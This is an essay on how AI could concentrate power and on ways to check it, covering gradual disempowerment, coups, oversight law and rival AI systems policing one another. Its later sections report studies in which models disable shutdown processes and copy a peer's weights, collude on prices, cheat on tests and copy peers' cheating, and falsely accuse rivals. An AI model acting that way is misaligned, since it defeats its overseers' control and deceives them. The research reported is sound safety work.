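People could also lose control of their governments without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because institutions need people's work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

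If AI did most of the work, the government could get its money from taxing AI companies instead of people's wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The government could also automate its police and army, so it would worry less about soldiers refusing orders. It could use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grew. Laws drafted by AI might become so complicated that nobody could challenge them without AI's help.

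Each change could have a respectable reason. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers may fear losing a war. Elections could continue throughout, while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

Attempts to help might make the problem worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can then afford food and housing, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. If it cuts the payments, they can't strike because they have no jobs. The researchers describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, which has its own problems.

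Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. They also cite a very high personal estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of human extinction through some gradual process of this kind at 50%, most of it between 2030 and 2040.

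There are good reasons to doubt this theory. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and the oil money has not made it a dictatorship, so established institutions can survive when a government gains another source of income. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, so its example tests only part of the theory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled when AI could do half of all jobs, the people doing the other half could still strike.

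People also have votes and money now, and could pass laws to protect their influence before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult because companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to shape those laws, and countries that hold back on AI may fall behind others.

A coup happens on a particular date and has identifiable culprits, which gives its opponents something to organise against. Gradual disempowerment would give them many more years to respond, but there would be no particular day when failing to protest was clearly a mistake. In both cases, people lose power because the institutions above them no longer need their cooperation.

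### When nobody meant it to happen

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent, which makes it a structural risk under the sorting test. It fits the definition of an unforeseen consequence less well, because researchers have now described it in detail. A company director who has read the warnings and automates anyway can't claim ignorance, though they can argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

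Motives may also be mixed. Kulveit and colleagues say governments might prefer AI to human officials partly because AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't build power bases of their own or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A minister who buys AI for that reason may not be thinking of a coup, but does want fewer people around who can say no, as a future dictator would.

A malicious leader can also exploit systems that honest people built years earlier. Suppose one government automates its tax inspections to save money, and the next links the tax records to police files to catch fraud. Ten years later, a treacherous new president uses the linked system to find something to charge every opposition politician with. The ministers who built the system were honest, and some may even have improved public services, but the president could hardly have done so much damage without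 their work. The best time to prevent it was probably a decade earlier, when the ministers were deciding whether to fund the system.

An investigator could therefore describe the same events as malice or as an unintended consequence, depending on where the investigation started. The choice matters because punishing only the president would leave the linked system in place for the next president, while treating the events as nobody's fault would leave the president unpunished.

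### Reasons to doubt that a coup would work

A group that plans to seize power through exclusive access to AI needs a lasting lead over its rivals. At present, several companies release models of similar strength within months of each other. A lead can also shrink as employees change jobs, ideas spread, and spies steal model weights. Amodei thinks a large lead would be decisive. He says a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

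Even a short lead could become large if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose a company automates its research six months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. If automation only doubles the speed, the leader has made one year's progress, which seems much less likely to be enough to defeat a state. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and research that has to wait for computers or experiments may not speed up much.

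The other two routes don't require such a lead. A president whose army relies on obedient AI could use the same model as every other country, and a hidden loyalty works best in a product that many people have bought. So evidence that rivals will catch up mainly eases the worry about company leaders and officials who plan to get far ahead of everyone else.

The need for physical force is a more general obstacle. AI can write orders and analyse intelligence, but somebody still has to guard the television station, repair the drones and arrest the judges. Until robots can do such work in large numbers, plotters will need people who can refuse. But coups have often succeeded with a small part of the army because the rest waited to see who would win. AI would therefore only need to replace enough of the planners, guards and informers to make resistance look hopeless.

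For the next few years, AI will probably help rulers who already command an army more than it helps outsiders trying to overthrow them. Surveillance technology is more advanced than robot soldiers. A ruler could use a system like the phone-tracking platform in Mali to find opponents before they organise.

States and courts would probably intervene if they noticed an attempt to seize power. A government can arrest a chief executive, seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. Amodei cites the East India Company as a company that came to behave like a state. It ruled much of India with its own army, but Parliament in London regulated it and in 1858 transferred its Indian territories to the Crown. The precedent suggests that a company can dominate people who have no vote over it, but that a strong state at home can eventually stop it. A company without allies in government therefore seems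 the least likely to succeed, unless its AI is far ahead of the state's.

A head of state is harder to stop, because the police and the army already answer to that office. Judges have no troops, and their rulings take effect because officials obey them. In South Korea, the lawmakers' vote and the court's ruling both mattered, but if the soldiers at the parliament had been machines that promptly carried out the president's orders, the lawmakers might never have got inside to vote. Countries that divide command among several forces, or between national and regional governments, would be better protected, as long as the forces don't all depend on the same AI.

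Speed and secrecy could also weaken these defences. Courts usually take weeks or months to act, and Amodei warns that an AI-assisted seizure of power could happen very quickly or in secret. Secrecy is easier inside a company than across a country, where a plot would have to escape the notice of thousands of officials.

### Would a human ruler be better than a misaligned system?

Some people think a dictator would be better than a misaligned AI system that took control. Almost any human ruler wants some people to survive, if only as family, admirers or subjects. A ruler also understands pain and affection from experience, may be open to persuasion and will eventually die. The Soviet Union, for example, became less murderous after Stalin's death. A superintelligent system that was indifferent to people might kill everyone, which would make any later improvement impossible.

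A takeover by a person could also be worse than a takeover by an AI system. Someone willing to betray a country's trust and rule it by force is likely to be more ruthless than most people, and may want revenge or enjoy humiliating others. An AI system with the wrong goals would have no obvious reason to be cruel. Developers also train their systems on human writing and try to make them considerate, so even a system whose training had partly failed might treat people better than a vindictive dictator would. A dictator's policies may also be more likely than in the past to survive the dictator's death, because loyal AI systems could keep enforcing them.

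Whether a human tyrant would be better than a misaligned AI depends largely on what the AI would do. If it would kill everyone, the tyrant is better in nearly every case, because survivors might one day recover their freedom. If it would run the world competently but ignore people's wishes, a sadistic tyrant could well be worse. Brian Tomasik reflects this uncertainty when he gives near-even odds that human control would lead to less suffering. People who expect misalignment to be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, therefore have a strong reason to prefer the tyrant, and those who expect milder failures have a weaker one.

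A takeover by people using AI may also be hard to separate from a takeover by the AI itself. A person using AI to seize power would have to give the systems weapons, passwords and authority while hiding the activity from most other people, who might otherwise have noticed that the systems had aims of their own. If the systems handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that their training had worked, but the plotter would get this evidence only after taking the risk.

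## How can power over AI be divided so that nobody dominates?

People who design governments have long had to plan without assuming that rulers will be good. James Madison defended the proposed American constitution this way in *The Federalist 51* (1788). If men were angels, he wrote, "no government would be necessary". Since they are not, he argued, a constitution has to make the government strong enough to control the people and then oblige it to control itself. Madison considered voters the main control on a government, but thought experience had shown that other safeguards were also needed.

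His answer was to divide power among several departments and give the people who run each one both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who enjoys being important has a reason to stop a president from ignoring the Senate, even if the senator doesn't care about liberty. Both the means and the motive are necessary. An inspector with the power to close a factory may not use it if he hopes to work there next year, and a neighbour who breathes the fumes may want the factory closed but can't close it.

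Madison wanted the members of each department to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and not to depend on them for pay. He expected the legislature to be the strongest department, so he wanted to split it in two. State and federal governments would also watch each other, which gave people a "double security". He distrusted the alternative, an authority independent of society that would protect the weak from the strong, because it might side with the strong or turn against everyone.

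### Five ways to divide power

Separation of functions keeps people from checking their own work. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because Nick Leeson ran both its trading in Singapore and the office that recorded the trades. He first used a hidden account to cover a colleague's small mistake, then used it to hide his own losses, which reached £827 million. If someone else had run that office, they would probably have caught both the error and the fraud. The checker needs complete records and a different boss from the people being checked.

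The closest form in AI is a safety team that can stop the team building a model. The safety team must also be willing to use that power. When OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the agents' message board in June 2026, they advised against interrupting the work.

Some actions are dangerous enough to need a second person's agreement. An American missile officer can't launch a missile alone. After the Germanwings crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, though Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, dropped the rule two years later. AI companies can require two people to approve copying a model's weights or changing its training data. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it required two-person approval for access to weights.

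Requiring two people to act together protects an AI model's weights better when fewer people have access. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, and that willing thieves can find each other. If 200 people have access and any one can act alone, there is an 87% chance that at least one is willing. Requiring two people lowers the chance of theft only to about 60%, because a group that large will often contain two willing thieves. With 20 people, the same rule lowers it from 18% to under 2%.

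Two-person approval also catches mistakes, as long as the second person checks carefully. It does much less to restrain whoever is in charge. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and an engineer may sign whatever the chief executive wants signed.

An independent auditor may find both frauds that insiders hide and mistakes they overlook. The auditor needs full access, a sound method and a reason to report bad news. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

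Independent evaluators such as METR do the closest equivalent work in AI. A client can still limit what they see, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI, argues that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Even a good audit may change nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

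A legislature can forbid a dangerous use of AI in advance, and a court can order an official or a company to stop. These powers guard mainly against malice and negligence, since people take more care when they may have to pay for harm. They can do little about an error nobody could have foreseen. Courts and legislatures also need information and time to act, and they depend on people obeying them.

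In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Competition law stops companies from shutting out rivals or colluding with them. Standard Oil controlled most US oil refining, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld its break-up into 34 companies. The law works best if regulators act before a company dominates and if its customers can leave. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*, points out that people can't take months of conversations with one company's AI system to a competitor. Stanger wants users to be able to move their history as they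 can move a phone number.

A malicious owner has less power when several AI companies compete than when there is only one. The effect of competition on error is less clear, because different models are less likely to share a fault, but companies racing each other may test less.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

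On December 3 the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31.

The Accord uses separation of functions and audits, which could catch many honest errors, but it is much weaker against a company's own leaders. The companies choose their auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common testing method. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

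That leaves the board as the final check. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the staff and investors had strong reasons to oppose it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he might remove a committee that displeased him.

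### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to make oversight compulsory, none of which was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
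|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power over companies | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Binding standards, and power to block a release |

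The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which gives companies a financial reason to prevent errors. It would also let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" and allows states to add their own safeguards.

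The *FRONTIER Act* introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in July shows how lawmakers can write Madison's ideas into a statute, though Trahan has not released the full revised version. Large developers would hire auditors to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The very largest, about five companies, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether those frameworks are good enough. That organisation would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The organisation would have a selfish reason to report problems, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

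The July text also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the company would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would then have up to 30 days to decide. The order would lapse by April 15 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one lasting 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The company could not ask a court to lift the provisional order except by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional, so for about six weeks its only other appeal would be to the Secretary or the Secretary's chosen officer.

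The July text did little about seizures of power. It defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and excluded the lawful activity of the federal government. A company leader who used AI to take over a ministry without hurting anyone would probably fall outside this definition. Developers would have had to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights, such as a hidden loyalty secretly added by an engineer, but it is less clear that they would have had to report a hidden loyalty authorised by the chief executive.

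Whether AI bills become law may depend more on politics than on how they are drafted. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and if every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

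### Who checks the author of a model's rules?

AI companies also write rules for their models. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have needed to seize power in the past. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold those using the power to account, and whether they are hiding their actions.

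OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses the subject less directly. It rules out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life, and calls for humanity to remain in control of how AI is used.

These rules could restore some of the protection that societies lose when AI replaces people who might refuse, but they work best against obvious plots. After a disputed election, both candidates might tell a model that they are defending the constitution, and the model might have only the information they chose to give it. It could then mistakenly help the usurper or refuse the rightful winner.

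Anthropic is harder to restrain than Claude's users because it can rewrite Claude's constitution and train a new model on the new version. The current constitution covers the Claude models available to the general public, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine the company's ability to correct and retrain it. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it means that Claude can refuse an illegitimate order from Anthropic and still shouldn't resist being retrained to stop refusing.

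Stanger cites as a precedent Facebook's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that the company set up in 2020 to review its content decisions. The board had more than $200 million in funding, but in January 2025 Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning it. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what it may review, and for how long.

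A better check would need someone the company can't dismiss. A law could require companies to publish every change to such rules and let government inspectors test the models that only insiders use. Inspectors could ask those models to help with a mock coup and see whether they refuse. Employees who notice a secret change would also need protection. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no protection for whistleblowers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

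### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, the US government refused to accept any restrictions on its use of Claude, including Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. After talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (The Hill). In March, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

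In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

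The government has a serious point, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that can block an unlawful order can also sabotage a lawful one. But as Dwarkesh pointed out, the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else. Labelling Anthropic a security risk goes further than switching suppliers, because it warns other companies what might happen if they ask for limits of their own.

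Anthropic's limits guarded against error as well as malice, since a weapon that chooses its own targets can misidentify a school bus or obey a tyrant. Neither a general nor a chief executive should have the last word on such limits. Congress could write them into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. In June, Senator Schiff introduced a bill along these lines, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would restrict the military's use of AI in lethal strikes and surveillance, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

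Without such a law, one company's refusal is a weak check. If five companies sell similar models and four accept the Pentagon's terms, the fifth loses a contract and the Pentagon loses very little. All five could agree to refuse, but that might break competition law.

### When rivals agree to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Six days later, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

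American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, for example by fixing prices or limiting what they produce. Four bakers can legally close on Sundays if each decides independently, but they may break the law if they agree to do it. The subscribers therefore need evidence of an agreement, and similar public statements by four executives are fairly weak evidence on their own.

A real agreement to slow down would be harder to defend, even with good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group couldn't overrule it by claiming that competition was unsafe.

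The rule makes sense as a check on power, because four companies that can agree to delay a model can also agree on who gets it first. But the rule leaves each company afraid that if it slows down alone, a less careful rival will overtake it. Schiff calls this a "collective action problem" in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would let AI companies share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Sharing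 the details of an attack helps every company defend itself and doesn't require any of them to withhold a product.

Companies also have more freedom to lobby together than to act together. American courts generally protect joint requests to the government, even for a law that would limit competition. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If Congress then set a speed limit, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, companies could obey the law without making an agreement among themselves. A legal limit seems better than a broad waiver because voters can replace the people who set it.

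### Can the checks be trusted?

A regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates. AI companies have the money and most of the experts, and rules that only they can afford to follow may keep smaller rivals out. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access" and government power to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Lawmakers should probably give more weight to the bills a company drafts than to its public proposals.

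Rasser argues that fear that companies will capture a regulator is a poor reason not to have one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its best models to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, and the public version stayed offline for 18 days. The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Outsiders still don't know whether anyone else had confirmed the finding. One company's private claim may have led to the shutdown of another company's product, which is close to what people fear from a captured regulator.

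Secrecy makes such episodes hard to judge. A June executive order set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Stanger reports that the test for choosing which models to review is classified, and that officials showed the rules privately to a handful of companies. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the White House to publish the rules so that the public can oversee the government. Companies are secretive too. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 40 incidents involving concentration of power to companies, whose filings with the American financial regulator left out 38 of them. Some details, such as how to make a pathogen, should stay secret, but the rules for deciding who may release a model don't seem to be among them.

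Delay may be the most immediate problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator had 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, and the largest companies had up to a year after the first licence to hire one. A company that releases a major model every four months would release four or five in 18 months.

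Making the regulator faster and stronger creates the danger Madison saw in an authority above society. An official who can halt any model could halt only those of the president's critics, until one friendly company was left. Government evaluators inside every AI company would also have access that a spy or a treacherous official would want. The July FRONTIER text tried to limit this danger by making its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still try to restrict a model by citing a different reason.

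The regulator in that text also failed Madison's tests. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge without the Senate's approval, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the official would have no fixed term, no budget and no power to demand documents. The same commentary recommends copying aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and a separate agency makes the rules, so investigators can blame the rules. Congress created the board by law, and it has lasted about sixty years. A similar board for cybersecurity existed only by executive order, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a major breach of American phone networks.

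Even a law gives less protection than it used to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protections that had kept presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. A president who disliked an AI investigation could therefore replace the investigator, leaving Congress and the courts to object.

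## Could rival AI systems keep one another in check?

Courts, regulators and auditors work at human speed, while AI systems increasingly deal with each other directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that dealings between AI agents could eventually outnumber all those that involve people. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so he wants to set them against each other. He made the case in the WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* and later expanded it into a book, *AIlien Minds* (2026).

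Brin argues that people have managed to restrain kings, feudal lords and other powerful bullies only by making them compete under rules. He lists five arenas where this happens: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. A lawyer looks for holes in the other side's case because she wants to win, and a scientist can make a name by refuting a famous result, so neither has to be a good person. Madison relied on the same idea when he set ambition against ambition, and Brin wants to extend it to AI systems.

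### Names, addresses and rewards

Brin thinks most people picture AI in one of three forms, none of which allows real rivalry. A few companies and governments might own all of it, which he compares to feudalism. It might copy itself throughout the internet, which would be chaos, or merge into a single all-powerful system, which would be despotism. He proposes a fourth form, in which AI systems are separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a lasting identity, so others could hold it responsible for its actions.

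A registration number alone would be too easy to fake. Brin wants every powerful system that seeks people's trust to keep what he calls a Soul Kernel in one specific piece of hardware, though most of the system's work could happen elsewhere. The kernel would serve as a driver's licence, which a customer or a rival could check by contacting that hardware to confirm which system they were dealing with. Weaker systems would need a stronger one to vouch for them.

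Suppose one AI system negotiates contracts for a shipping firm, and a rival system discovers that the first has been forging safety certificates. The rival publishes the evidence, and a tribunal finds it convincing. The rival receives extra memory or processing power as a reward. The forger loses its kernel and has to find another host that the public trusts, or offer a revised version of itself. If the forger had no fixed identity, its owner could delete it and start an identical copy under a new name.

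Brin doubts that regulation could do this alone, since laws take years to pass and any country or company can opt out, whereas customers can immediately refuse to deal with an unregistered system. He also wants AI systems to denounce bad behaviour that nobody defined in advance. The idea is attractive because nobody can list every future kind of cheating, but a tribunal still needs some standard for deciding what counts as wrong. Brin leaves the design of the tribunal to others and asks only that people keep a say in the standard.

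Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the chapter on AI in the book *Gaming the Future*, makes a related case that relies more on trade. It describes civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, because institutions let millions of specialists with different goals solve problems together. AI systems could join these institutions as further specialists. People would not have to agree on the right values for a machine, as long as each machine could pursue its goals only through voluntary dealings and none was large compared with all the others combined. The chapter also warns that a nuclear-armed government would have reason to strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was about to build a single dominant system.

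Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and is married to Anthropic's president, describes a narrower version in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, in which developers use AI systems to check one another. One system does a job, and the developer rewards a second for showing convincingly that the first one's answer is misleading. A system with bad aims might also stay silent about a software flaw it could exploit later, but one rewarded only for reporting flaws would do better to report it, especially if competitors might report it first.

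Karnofsky thinks using rival AI systems to check one another could fail if the systems cooperated against people, or if their arguments became too hard for people to judge. He compares a person judging such arguments to an eight-year-old listening to one adult accuse another of deceit.

All these proposals depend on several conditions holding at once. No AI system can be far stronger than the rest. The systems must have different interests and be able to see each other's misconduct. People must remain a party to any agreement the systems reach among themselves. Defenders must be able to stop an attack once somebody has noticed it.

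### Will the rivals stay equal?

The leading commercial models are fairly evenly matched, but Brin's rewards could change that. Suppose ten systems start with equal computing power, and one is so good at catching the others that its rewards increase its computing power by 10% a month while the others gain none. After two years, it has more computing power than the other nine combined.

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) suggests that AI systems that grow and behave well be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller systems of the right size to compete fairly. But the parts would probably share the original's aims and weaknesses, so splitting a system might not add any real rivals. Brin concedes that some system will try to dominate or flood the world with its offspring, and says that people must at some point trust their children. In a later post, *Contemplating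 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he expects AI systems to divide easily into independent units, but to find it harder to keep those units separate enough to compete sincerely.

### Do they have different interests?

Rival sellers have a reason to undercut each other, so pricing is a good test of whether AI systems compete. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to do so, partly to avoid price wars. Small, apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

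The result also depends on what the agents can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves if they set a price every period and saw their rivals' past prices. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices, moved towards competitive prices. The two designs differ in more than one way, but the finding complicates Brin's argument, because the information rivals need to catch each other cheating can also help them cooperate.

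Penalties seem to work better than instructions at preventing collusion. In *Institutional AI* (2026), severe collusion occurred in 50% of simulated market runs without any rules, 44.4% when the agents had a written ban, and 5.6% when an institution could also impose fines. *Colosseum* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended towards collusion when they had a secret channel, though they often agreed on a plan in their messages and then didn't carry it out.

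AI systems may also protect each other when they have nothing obvious to gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which eight leading models learned about another AI system and their past dealings with it. All eight protected it in some trials without being told to, for example by disabling a shutdown process or copying its weights to another server. They did this even when they recognised the other system as uncooperative. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers' possible explanations include imitation of human protectiveness and a general reluctance to harm other agents. Either would be a problem for a tribunal that punishes an AI system by taking away its home, because AI witnesses might sympathise with the accused system.

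The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 helped each other too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents used methods others had posted on the message board, and that some might have failed without those methods. But nobody had offered the agents a reward for exposing each other, so the incident doesn't test Brin's plan.

### Will they report misconduct, and report it honestly?

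An AI agent may see harm that no company can see. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the company running one agent can't observe what happens when that agent passes infected code to someone else's agent. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) therefore argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing to outsiders who can correct it.

Current models differ greatly in how often they report another agent's cheating. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of three agents programming tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced that it had faked the answer and that everyone did the same. Two Claude models never cheated and mentioned the fourth member's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final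 reports. The other five models mentioned it in 0% to 20% of their reports, although one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never read the announcement.

The confession also led other agents to cheat more. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the fourth member was silent, 98% when that member confessed, and 45% when that member described handling the problem honestly. Several agents justified their cheating as the team's normal practice. AI systems meant to monitor one another can therefore pick up their peers' misconduct, though honest peers can reduce it. A reward for reporting might have produced different behaviour.

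Rewards also create a risk of false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or fished from a shared lake. Half the agents were bad. Any agent could report another, and at first every report removed the accused from the game. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, bad agents falsely accused honest competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents had learned only from unrelated material, such as poor medical advice, and worked out this tactic themselves.

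On the lake, the same kind of bad agent mostly told the truth, because anyone who took too many fish left fewer for the others. Being harmed by the offence made agents honest in a way that merely being the offender's rival did not. This suggests that the best informers in Brin's scheme would be systems that lose something when others cheat, rather than systems that gain whenever a competitor is punished, which have as much reason to invent offences as to find them.

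Ye and Steinhardt got their most dependable results by scoring each agent's reliability over time. An agent starts with a score of two-thirds. If true and false reports counted equally, an agent with ten true reports and five false ones would keep that score, so it could hide its lies among honest complaints. So they made each false report count more than the one before. If the first counts as three, the second as six and so on, that agent's score drops to about 0.21, and it would take four reports from agents with scores that low to start an investigation. Across 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent, this method came first or second of five in 11. Expelling anyone who made a false report did very well in some settings but worse than chance in another, because honest agents make mistakes too.

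### Can they see the same thing and miss it together?

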